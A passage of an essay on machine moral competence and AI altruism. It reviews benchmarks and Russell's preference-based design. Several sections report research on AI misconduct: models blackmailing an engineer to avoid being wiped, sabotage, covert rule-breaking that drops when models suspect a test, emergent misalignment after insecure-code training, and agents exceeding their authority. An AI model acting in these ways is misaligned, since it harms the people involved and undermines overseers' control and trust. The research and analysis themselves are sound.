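They agree with Semler about what is possible in principle and what current systems lack, but their argument is unlikely to persuade Véliz. Rawls wanted an account of persons that citizens could share without first settling disputes about the nature of the mind. But someone who thinks understanding involves feeling will take his word "understand" to require feeling, and will deny that a system without feelings could have a sense of justice.

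### Evidence for each account

The accounts differ sharply in what could count as evidence that a machine satisfies them, and two of them rule out behavioural tests altogether.

| Account or condition | What it demands | What could show that a machine meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Six abilities | Following, giving and extending correct moral explanations | Correct conclusions and reasons in changed cases unlike those in its training text |
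| Knowing right from wrong | Moral verdicts that are correct and not lucky, with or without explanations | Verdicts that change with the morally relevant facts and survive rewording and bad objections |
| Uncodifiable sensitivity | Noticing what matters in situations that no rule anticipates | Attention to moral features of unfamiliar situations when nobody has asked about them |
| Right reasons | Acting because of what makes the act right | Choices that track harm rather than approval when the two diverge, with matching evidence from the system's internal activity |
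| Consciousness | Felt experience | No behaviour, since a zombie would behave the same way; it would take an accepted theory of which physical systems are conscious |
| Motivation | Being moved by one's own moral judgements | Choices that fit its stated verdicts even when they cost it something and nobody appears to be watching |
| Accountability | A position in which others can demand reasons and impose sanctions | No test of the machine; people would have to create institutions that gave it such a position |

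## What tests of language models show

Researchers can test some of these conditions directly. Suppose a company that sells smart-home equipment uses a language model as a support agent and tells it to recommend a bigger plan to customers who need one. A confused elderly woman, who has turned down an upgrade before because she could not afford it, contacts the agent. If the model can explain why selling her the upgrade might be wrong, it knows the reasons. If its recommendation changes when the price goes up, but not when someone rewords the case, it is probably using them. If it does not try to sell her the upgrade even though its instructions favour a sale, it may be moved by them. A model could know the reasons without using them, or use them to reach a verdict without acting on it.

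*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* by academics and Google DeepMind researchers, separates moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing acceptable outputs by whatever route, while competence also requires the right reasons. Joshua May, one of the researchers, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Some researchers have inferred that models have moral expertise, but May thinks plausible-sounding advice is not enough to show this.

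The roadmap names three obstacles to testing for competence, one of which is imitation. Models have been trained on the standard moral tests and much of the commentary on them, so a model may give a good answer from memory. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases designed to expose this, including one about artificial insemination in which, as UAB Reporter describes it, a father becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on familiar associations might mistake this case for incest.

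Another obstacle is that many details can matter morally, and which ones do depends on the context. Lying to your husband about your plans is usually wrong, but not if you are arranging his surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The proposed tests change both relevant and irrelevant details in one scenario to see whether the model's verdict changes only when it should. They also vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when researchers asked for a brief open reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

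The remaining obstacle is moral pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, and better-designed test questions do not remove those differences. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need an international effort to write culturally specific tests.

Changing the details of a moral case is a good way to test whether a model uses moral reasons. It is weaker evidence of whether those reasons motivate the model, since a swindler who wanted to look respectable could also learn which details excuse a lie, such as planning a surprise party, and which are irrelevant, such as the day of the week. May believes that current systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it.

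### Clean cases and noisy ones

Most tests check whether models match human judgements on curated scenarios, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts*. This is a weak standard because a model can meet it by copying human errors. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

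Curated scenarios also leave out most irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this helps the models. In the first, they gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12 short scenarios from published datasets. Each model had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement, and say what else it would want to know. Twenty-two members of the public did the same for a few scenarios each, and the researchers selected the best human answer to each scenario. Then 590 raters compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the selected human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

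The margins were small, though. Kilov and colleagues analysed the ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that turns raters' choices into rewards. GPT-4o's largest advantage, in picking out relevant features, was 0.33 on that scale, which means a rater would prefer its answer with probability exp(0.33) / (1 + exp(0.33)), or about 58%. Raters may also choose an answer because it sounds thoughtful, a weakness this measure shares with reward models.

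For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than the human participants at picking out what mattered. People who come across an injured man in the street ignore his clothes and the day of the week without effort, but the published scenarios left out such details, so the models hadn't needed to filter them out.

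Good results on the clean cases are evidence that the models had learned the kinds of reasons people give. The noisy cases test whether the models could use those reasons, because a model can't take account of a fact it has missed. All six models are now old, and newer ones may well be better at filtering out noise.

Morally irrelevant details can also sway a model's verdict directly. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity, according to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). This shows that something other than moral reasons played a large part in those judgements. Moral reasons may still have played a part, since moods sway people's judgements too.

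### Marking the reasoning

A correct verdict reveals little about how a model reached it, so *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades the reasoning instead. Fifty-three people with degrees or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote scoring rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. His psychologist has refused to certify it as an emotional-support animal, and he is thinking of buying a letter online. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 to +3, with negative weights for faults.

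An answer's score is the share of the total weight it earns by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the faults. If a rubric had four criteria, weighted +3, +2, +2 and −3, an answer that met the first two and avoided the fault would score (3 + 2 + 3) / 10, or 80%.

Chiu and colleagues mainly scored thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. For closed models, they usually had only a summary of this text. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, judged whether each trace met each criterion. On average, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. The paper's running text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify the risk that students who relied on a tutor would think less for themselves and so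 play worse in an approaching tournament.

The benchmark scores had almost no relation to ability in mathematics, coding or general reasoning. They did not rise with model size either, and the largest model never scored highest in any of the five model families that Chiu and colleagues compared. The researchers suspect that smaller models score higher because they write out more of their intermediate steps. When they adjusted for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families, so the benchmark partly measures how much a model writes down.

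To check that the rubrics were fair, expert philosophers wrote the best answers they could to 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each. One group averaged 0.53 out of a possible 1, and a group arguing for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55, so the rubrics evidently don't favour one side. Since the philosophers also fell well short of a perfect score, a middling score is not much evidence that a model reasons badly.

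*MoReBench* mostly tests whether a model uses reasons, since the model has to raise and weigh considerations without being reminded of them. It tests this only in written argument, where the model's conclusion has no consequences.

### Can a model write the marking scheme?

Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark set models and philosophers different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models had to write an answer, and a good answer leaves some things out. Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task of writing rubrics, for 100 of the dilemmas. The judge from *MoReBench* then checked whether each of the philosophers' criteria had the same underlying point as something in the model's rubric.

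| Model | Philosophers' criteria captured by the model's rubric (%) | Score of the model's open answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The three frontier models scored highest, capturing between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria, weighted by importance. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the low scores on open-ended answers came largely from how the benchmark elicited and graded those answers.

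They also argue that the models' rubrics included points the philosophers had missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers', a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They had picked the dilemmas in which the philosophers' rubrics seemed to contain the most unmatched points.

Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow. Chiu and colleagues had told the philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to find and rewrite criteria that broke this rule, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a reviewer. In the German shepherd case, one criterion required an answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room is a suitable and humane place for a large, active dog. The rewritten version required the answer to consider the dog's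 welfare and whether dormitory life would suit it. The judge failed an answer under the original wording but passed the same answer under the new one. Overall, 44% of the criteria were rewritten, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar are right that leaving out a consideration does not show ignorance of it. But the small models' scores, in the lower half of the table, make their interpretation harder to accept. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, with about three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), yet it captured 81.2% of the criteria. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on open answers, every frontier model beat every small one by almost ten points or more. Either very small models know nearly all the considerations that philosophers list, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or the measure is too lenient.

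The measure may inflate scores and understate differences between models. The judge compared one criterion at a time with the model's entire rubric and answered yes or no, with credit only for a yes. A long rubric full of broad points, such as the effects on everyone involved, gives a lenient judge many chances to say yes. Suppose the judge recognised every real match but also said yes to 60% of the criteria that a rubric lacked. A model that actually captured 53% of the criteria would then score 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.6, or about 81%. One that captured 73% would score 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.6, or about 89%, so a difference of twenty percentage points would shrink to eight.

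The 60% is invented, and the judge may be much stricter. Chiu and colleagues found that its marking of answers agreed fairly well with people's, scoring at least 76.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. But deciding whether two criteria make the same point is a different task. When Zhu and Lazar matched criteria using only a numerical measure of text similarity, 53.5% of the philosophers' points had a close counterpart. That figure is probably too low, because the measure misses many paraphrases, and they warn that it is not sensitive to moral content. A useful control would be to give the judge a rubric that a model had written for a different dilemma. If that rubric captured 70% of the criteria, a score of 81% would be weak evidence that the model understood the particular dilemma.

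The other two arguments are also weaker than they seem. Most of the models' extra points concern how to reason, such as framing the dilemma fairly, connecting reasons to a conclusion or admitting uncertainty. Without the categories of practical wisdom and epistemic humility, the ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.4. On consequences and harms, the philosophers had slightly more unmatched points than the models. The rewriting also made the criteria easier to meet. One criterion had required answers to mention the bad precedent someone would set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The rewritten version was about the significance of the therapist's recommendation, and almost any relevant answer would meet it. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2.

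Even so, the reply makes it hard to maintain that current models are ignorant of moral reasons. A model trained on many moral arguments should be able to list the considerations they mention, and apparently even a small one can, but using those considerations is harder. Llama 3.2 3B seems to have put a good deal into its rubrics that it left out of its answers, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the two columns follow slightly different scoring rules. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics cannot establish whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it, and that their results don't settle whether models reach judgements for the right sort of reasons.

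### Tests without a moral standard

All of these rubrics depend on somebody's view of what matters. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark could measure whether a system is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers, and they think researchers who supply those answers are assuming, without argument, that objective moral facts exist. Dilemmas make the problem worse, because philosophers use cases such as the trolley problem to bring out conflicts between theories. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both fully understand such a case and still disagree about what to do. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to talk about values and to say whose values they mean.

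This is a good objection to a single score for ethics. It is weaker against a test of whether a model's moral judgments ignore the day of the week, because hardly anyone thinks morality depends on the day. Researchers can also grade how well a model reasons within a moral theory without endorsing that theory. When Chiu and colleagues did this, models scored higher on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning (65.9% and 64.8%) than on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%).

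Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to avoid assuming a moral theory by testing only whether a model's choices form a coherent policy. They propose four conditions:

- Stability: rewording a case does not change the verdict.
- Monotonicity: as one relevant quantity increases, such as the amount of harm, the verdict may change once but does not swing back and forth.
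- Decisiveness: the model does not choose as if by tossing a coin.
- Pareto viability: when everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, the model takes that option.

The elderly customer comes from one of their three scenarios. In another, an agent detects a chemical leak while under instructions to wait for legal review. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial service asks how it uses data, and the agent must either answer or send a link. The researchers worded each scenario in five ways and varied the stakes over five levels. They ran nine models 100 times on each of the 25 combinations, then did further runs in which extra information made one option clearly right.

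No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Rewording a scenario without changing the stakes shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking a particular action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, rewording shifted such a rate by more than 50 points in at least one case. Good results in one scenario also did not carry over to the next. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the question about data.

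Many of the failures were in decisiveness. Libert and colleagues measure this by calculating 1 − 4p(1 − p) at each level of the stakes, where p is the share of runs in which a model acts, and averaging the results. A model that acts in 90% of runs scores 0.64, and one that acts in half of them scores 0. On the question about data, six of the nine models scored below 0.2. Decisiveness is a more debatable condition than stability, since someone torn between two defensible options might reasonably choose differently on different days.

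The models did respond to moral considerations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost the woman very little, and in 2% when it cost half her monthly pension. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 for monotonicity. So the models often used a relevant reason, but irrelevant wording could outweigh it.

Sticking firmly to a principle also caused trouble when the reason for it no longer applied. In the scenario about data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured disclosure so strongly that it insisted on reading out the company's internal information, even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online.

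Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because an agent can score well while behaving badly. An agent that sold the upgrade to every pensioner would be perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive. In the chemical scenario, several models earned high scores by going along with the engineer on site no matter how much damage the leak threatened. Libert and colleagues suggest that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that anyone can align. Three scripted scenarios are limited support for that conclusion, especially without a comparison with people, whose choices also vary with wording. But a shift of 99 points is large enough that a verdict from a single prompt provides almost no evidence of what the model would do in a similar case.

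### Justifications and choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* examines whether the choices language models make in moral dilemmas match the justifications they give. It covers 13 models and six well-known dilemmas, including one in which a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. AI judges sorted more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

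About half of adults reason mainly at the fourth stage, where rules and social order matter most, and perhaps a fifth reason mainly at the top two. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers. Ministral 8B, the smallest model, had an average stage of 5.17. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

Justifications and choices mostly matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, particularly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to use universal principles to justify choices that the study assigned to stages three and four. This mismatch, which the paper calls "moral decoupling", was smallest in large models trained for reasoning. The paper treats it as evidence for "moral ventriloquism", the broader hypothesis that alignment training has taught models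 to sound morally mature without the development that normally lies behind such language.

There is quite good evidence that models can easily produce sophisticated moral language. The mismatch is harder to interpret, because Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons rather than to their choices. The same choice can therefore fit different stages. Heinz might steal the drug because life matters more than property, or because his wife's family would think badly of him if he didn't. The study also used some of the most discussed dilemmas in psychology, for which a model has plenty of mature answers to copy. It raises a fair doubt about whether models use the reasons they state, but it can't show whether those reasons would influence a model that had something to lose.

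### Training on reasons

Researchers at Anthropic have tested how models act when they have something to lose. In one fictional scenario, a model working as an agent reads in a company's emails that a man called Kyle plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. One recognised a moral objection, calling blackmail an ethical grey area in its reasoning, but decided that its goal of serving American interests came first and went ahead.

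In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour away. They generated thousands of similar situations in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to do so. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

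The researchers then produced new transcripts with added instructions, such as to be honest or to think carefully about the role of AI, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined in every transcript, but it more often discussed its values and explained why the act would be wrong. Training on the best version of this data reduced misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

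In a third dataset, the user rather than the assistant faced a dilemma. The user asked for advice, and the assistant gave a considered reply in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the large dataset of explained refusals, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the tests required the model to act and the training only had it give advice. By far the most important step came before training, when Claude reread each reply beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

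These are the most direct comparisons of training on good conduct with training on the reasons for it. They suggest that the reasons help, even in situations unlike the training. It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the instructions and the rewriting probably improved the replies in other ways, such as care and consistency. A stricter experiment would compare these transcripts with refusals of the same length and polish that gave irrelevant reasons. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several of their findings or rule out misconduct that their tests would miss.

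Researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution before the usual training on conversations. Training on these documents and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories targeted blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so the text they had learned affected what they did.

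Two other results make it doubtful that concern for the victim is what stops the model. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, although Kyle's interest in not being blackmailed is the same whatever the agent is called. Trained models also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe. The model seems to have learned, in part, how a character named Claude behaves. If its good behaviour depends on the name, it does not depend only on the moral reasons. This may still be a good route to decent conduct, and people also learn partly by trying to live up to an idea of themselves.

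OpenAI's deliberative alignment method also puts principles into training. In 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues described teaching reasoning models the text of safety rules and training them to work through the relevant ones before answering. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used the method to teach principles against secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model took such covert actions about 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% after it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the principles and how much from additional training on good behaviour. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models' belief that they were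 being tested.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to behave badly in one task can also make it behave badly in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

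Training a model to write bad code also changed its behaviour in other areas, which suggests that its values are connected, perhaps through something like a general picture of what kind of assistant it is. If the values were stored as separate rules, the training should have changed only the rule about code. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this connection in 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside such models that was associated with morally disreputable characters, and they could increase or reduce the misconduct by adjusting it. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to reverse most of the damage.

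Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that each user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly hostile. The code was the same, but the assistant was now helping a teacher instead of deceiving a user. What the model learned therefore depended on what made the action right or wrong, not only on the action itself.

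These experiments show that training can teach a model to distinguish acts by the reasons behind them, and that those distinctions can affect its conduct far from the training examples. They also show how easily its conduct can change. A decent adult who spent a month writing careless code for an employer would not normally come to favour enslaving people, because she has other reasons and attachments that would stop her. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the authority their developers had given them, so a model's ability to state a limit is poor evidence that it will keep to that limit when breaking it would help finish a task.

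## Altruism as a design principle

An agent that breaks its limits to finish a task is putting the task ahead of people. Some researchers would prefer a machine with no aim except to benefit people. Hewson (2024) argues in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* for building in kindness as a motive, meaning a form of altruism that tries to maximise the reward of others.

Altruism means giving weight to someone else's good for its own sake. Suppose Ruth drives her elderly neighbour Tom to the hospital every Tuesday. If she does it only because the care agency she works for told her to, she is being obedient and will stop when the agency cancels the trips. If she does it because Tom once mended her roof, she is reciprocating and may stop when she feels they are even. If the street has a rota and Tuesday is her turn, she may be acting out of fairness and will see no reason to do more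 than her share. If she is altruistic, she drives Tom because the treatment is good for him. She would carry on even if nobody had told her to, he could never repay her and it was someone else's turn. She might also refuse if he asked her to take him to a quack.

Some definitions also require the altruist to give something up. A sacrifice makes altruism easier to detect because it rules out some selfish motives, but Ruth could enjoy the drive and still be doing it for Tom.

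### Russell's three principles

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes three principles for designing machines. The first, as he words it in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that the "machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". The second is that the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and the third is that its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

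Russell calls a machine purely altruistic if its only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, because that objective makes no reference to the machine itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he contrasts such a machine with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which have a separate law requiring them to protect their own existence. Russell thinks that law is unnecessary because a machine with this objective will keep itself in working order for as long as that is useful to people.

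The altruistic objective would be dangerous without uncertainty about what people want, because a machine that was sure would have no reason to listen when they objected. In an example from Quanta Magazine, Robbie the robot can book Harriet an expensive hotel room. It estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, so booking looks better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. But Robbie can also ask her first, and she will refuse if the room is worth less than 0 to her. If every value in the range is equally likely, she agrees 60% of the time, with an average gain of 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This assumes that Harriet knows what she wants. If Robbie had been certain that the room was worth exactly 10, asking would have gained nothing. Her answer is also behaviour that Robbie can learn from to make a better guess next time.

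A machine built on Russell's principles gives weight to what people prefer, which may differ from what is good for them, and gives no independent weight to anyone else. In the comments on *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Russell's book, one reader asks why animals' preferences shouldn't count too. The machine would spare a pig only if people wanted it to. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, reports Russell's answer to a similar worry about factory farming. He argues that following people's preferences is better than letting one programmer impose ideals on everyone, and that the machine's behaviour will improve as people's views do. That is a reasonable argument about who should have power over machines, but leaving animals out is still a moral decision, which the designer makes before the machine has learned anything.

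### When people want others to suffer

Adding up preferences becomes harder when people have preferences about each other. Russell uses a simple formula for this:

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + C × w(Bob)

Here U is how well an outcome satisfies Alice's preferences, w is a person's well-being, and C is how much Alice cares about Bob. Alice wants Bob to do well if C is positive, is indifferent to him if C is 0, and wants him to do badly if C is negative.

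Suppose ten people watch Bob lose 4 units of well-being, and each has C = −0.5. Their own well-being does not change, but each gains −0.5 × −4 = 2 units of satisfaction. A machine that adds up everyone's preferences counts +20 for the onlookers and −4 for Bob. The total is +16, so the machine harms Bob.

The same thing happens whenever the number of onlookers multiplied by the size of C is more than 1. At C = −0.5, three onlookers are enough. A million strangers who each dislike Bob very slightly (C = −0.00001) would together count for +40. Real people have preferences like these. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games in which some players make others worse off even when it costs them something.

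Robbie's uncertainty does not protect Bob, because Robbie has made no mistake about anyone's preferences. If Robbie asks everyone what they want, the onlookers will confirm that they want Bob to suffer. Bob will object, but Robbie has already counted his 4 units.

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, out of the sum. With each negative C set to 0, the onlookers add nothing to the total, which is −4, so the machine leaves Bob alone. This is the right answer, but excluding those preferences is a moral judgement. The machine could not have learned it by adding up preferences, because harming Bob raised the total when all of them were counted.

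A defender of Russell's approach could say that the machine might learn the exclusion from other preferences, because most people presumably don't want anyone's malice to count. But if the onlookers want theirs to count, a vote among the eleven people involved goes ten to one against Bob. Anyone who consulted the wider public instead would need a reason to trust it over the crowd. Harsanyi argued for the exclusion without relying on a vote. He thought that goodwill towards other people gives us a duty to satisfy their preferences, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. This seems right, and it shows that the exclusion depends on a view about why preferences matter. Quanta Magazine reports Russell's hunch that programmers could successfully give harmful preferences less weight, but then the programmers would be making the judgement.

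The machine would also need to recognise malice. Suppose Bob had swindled the ten onlookers and they wanted him to lose the money. C could still be −0.5, but they might want justice. Edge distinguishes spite from altruistic punishment, which means punishing someone for breaking a social norm. To apply Harsanyi's rule, the machine would have to know why the onlookers wanted Bob to lose, and whether their reason was good.

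The economist Yew-Kwang Ng goes further and argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for each other's welfare, whether kind or malicious. This has some merit because it removes the advantage of being popular. If Bob had ten friends with C = +0.5, a gain of 4 units for him would count as 24, and a machine would favour him over a friendless man who stood to gain 20. Under Ng's rule, only the 4 would count. But the rule ignores only concern that does not affect a person's own welfare, so any pleasure the onlookers took in Bob's loss would still count.

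Rules that exclude some preferences give somebody the power to decide which ones to discard. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude choices made rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected that this made his theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. The objection is weaker against excluding malice, because the victim's liberty is also at stake.

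### Helping without knowing the goal

A machine could avoid weighing people's wants by helping them do whatever they want. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) is an early proposal of this kind. One program, the helper, assists another, the leader, without being told the leader's goal. The helper earns reward for increasing the leader's choice, which in the simplest version is the number of different states the leader could reach within a fixed number of steps. If the leader can reach five squares while a door is shut and twelve while it is open, opening the door raises the helper's reward from 5 to 12.

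Counting states is impractical in large settings, so the researchers also used entropy, a measure of how varied the leader's moves are likely to be:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible move. If the leader has four equally likely moves, H is 2. If it can make only one, H is 0. The method is based on the idea that having more options makes most goals easier to reach, although this may not be true of a particular goal.

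In one test, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In a second game, two players had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper eventually did about as well as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to protect the leader from its pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than when the helpers had trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the measure of choice worked better here because it gave the helpers constant feedback, whereas the leader's penalty came only when a pursuer caught it.

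The method also failed when the researchers put the apple at the end of a dead-end hallway and gave the helper a short horizon. The leader could reach few places from inside the hallway, so the helper blocked the entrance, which kept the leader from the apple, its only goal. A longer horizon fixed this.

Increasing people's choices would not fix every case, because people sometimes want fewer options. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party does not want them back after his fourth drink, even though returning them would give him more choice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a related approach for groups, in which a robot increases a combined measure of human power without forming any beliefs about people's goals. The robot's designers still have to decide how to combine different people's power. A robot that knows nothing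 about goals also cannot tell whether a man will use an extra option to visit his mother or to stalk his former wife.

### Learning a group's generosity

Other researchers have tried to teach machines how altruistic to be by having them watch people. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, recruited 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game in one-minute rounds. Two players made onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. The participant's stove was near the onions, while the other player, which was secretly a program, had to walk much further. Participants could pass it an onion over a small bridge, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup.

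In the first round, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14. The standard deviations within the groups, 0.28 and 0.21, were much larger than the gap between them. The groups also differed in other ways, including gender (78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants), so culture may not explain the whole gap.

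Some of this sharing may have been motivated by fairness, since it made up for the other player's longer walk. Reciprocity may have influenced sharing later in the game. In the second round, participants moved to the worse side of the kitchen, and the program helped half of them. When they moved back for the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than they had in the first round, while the others did not.

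Oliveira and colleagues then applied inverse reinforcement learning to 2,958 recordings of what people did after picking up an onion in the first round. Players gave the onion away in 476 of them. The algorithm fitted a reward function to each group's recordings, using 18 numbers describing the state of the game, such as where the player was standing and whether the other player had an onion. In all six new kitchen layouts used for testing, the agent trained on Latino players assigned a higher value to sharing, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White players.

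The next test used money instead of onions. At each of 100 steps, a trained agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The poorer agent spent an average of 1.2 units a step but earned only about 0.25, so it would soon run out of money without help. Both trained agents assigned a value of 1 to having money themselves. The agent trained on Latino players assigned a value of 0.27 to the other agent having money, compared with 0.08 for the agent trained on White players, and it donated more often.

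This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers matched onions in the game to money in the new task by hand. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed in the same way.

"Learned altruism" here means that an agent adopts, rather than only infers, a weight estimated from a group's average behaviour. But the weight is on the other player having an onion, and none of the 18 numbers records whether that player made any soup. Ruth would stop driving Tom to the hospital if the treatment were making him worse, whereas this agent would keep passing onions to someone who had no use for them. It would also have become meaner if it had learned from a meaner group. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that such agents could pick up prejudice, and suggest filters to block discriminatory behaviour. Like Harsanyi's exclusion, these filters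 would have to come from outside the behaviour the agents learn from.

### Altruistic or servile

Russell writes in "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control" that his robot, unlike a human employee, "has no interests of its own". A critic could say such a machine is servile rather than altruistic. In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who defers to her husband in everything because she does not properly appreciate that her own wishes count. Hill thought she was servile because she failed to understand or value her own rights.

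If the robot has no interests, it has no such rights to undervalue, so it is not servile in Hill's sense. Altruism does not require interests either, since something could give weight to another's good without having a good of its own. We would not admire the robot as we admire Ruth, who gives up her Tuesdays, but its owners presumably care more about getting help than about admiring it.

This reply fails if the machine can feel. Russell told 80,000 Hours that if machines had subjective experience, people might have to give up the whole enterprise, because keeping control could mean inflicting unlimited suffering. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested making the machines extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Russell answered that even this did not seem right, since we would not want to give a person drugs to make them happy to be a servant forever.

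### Help that people don't want

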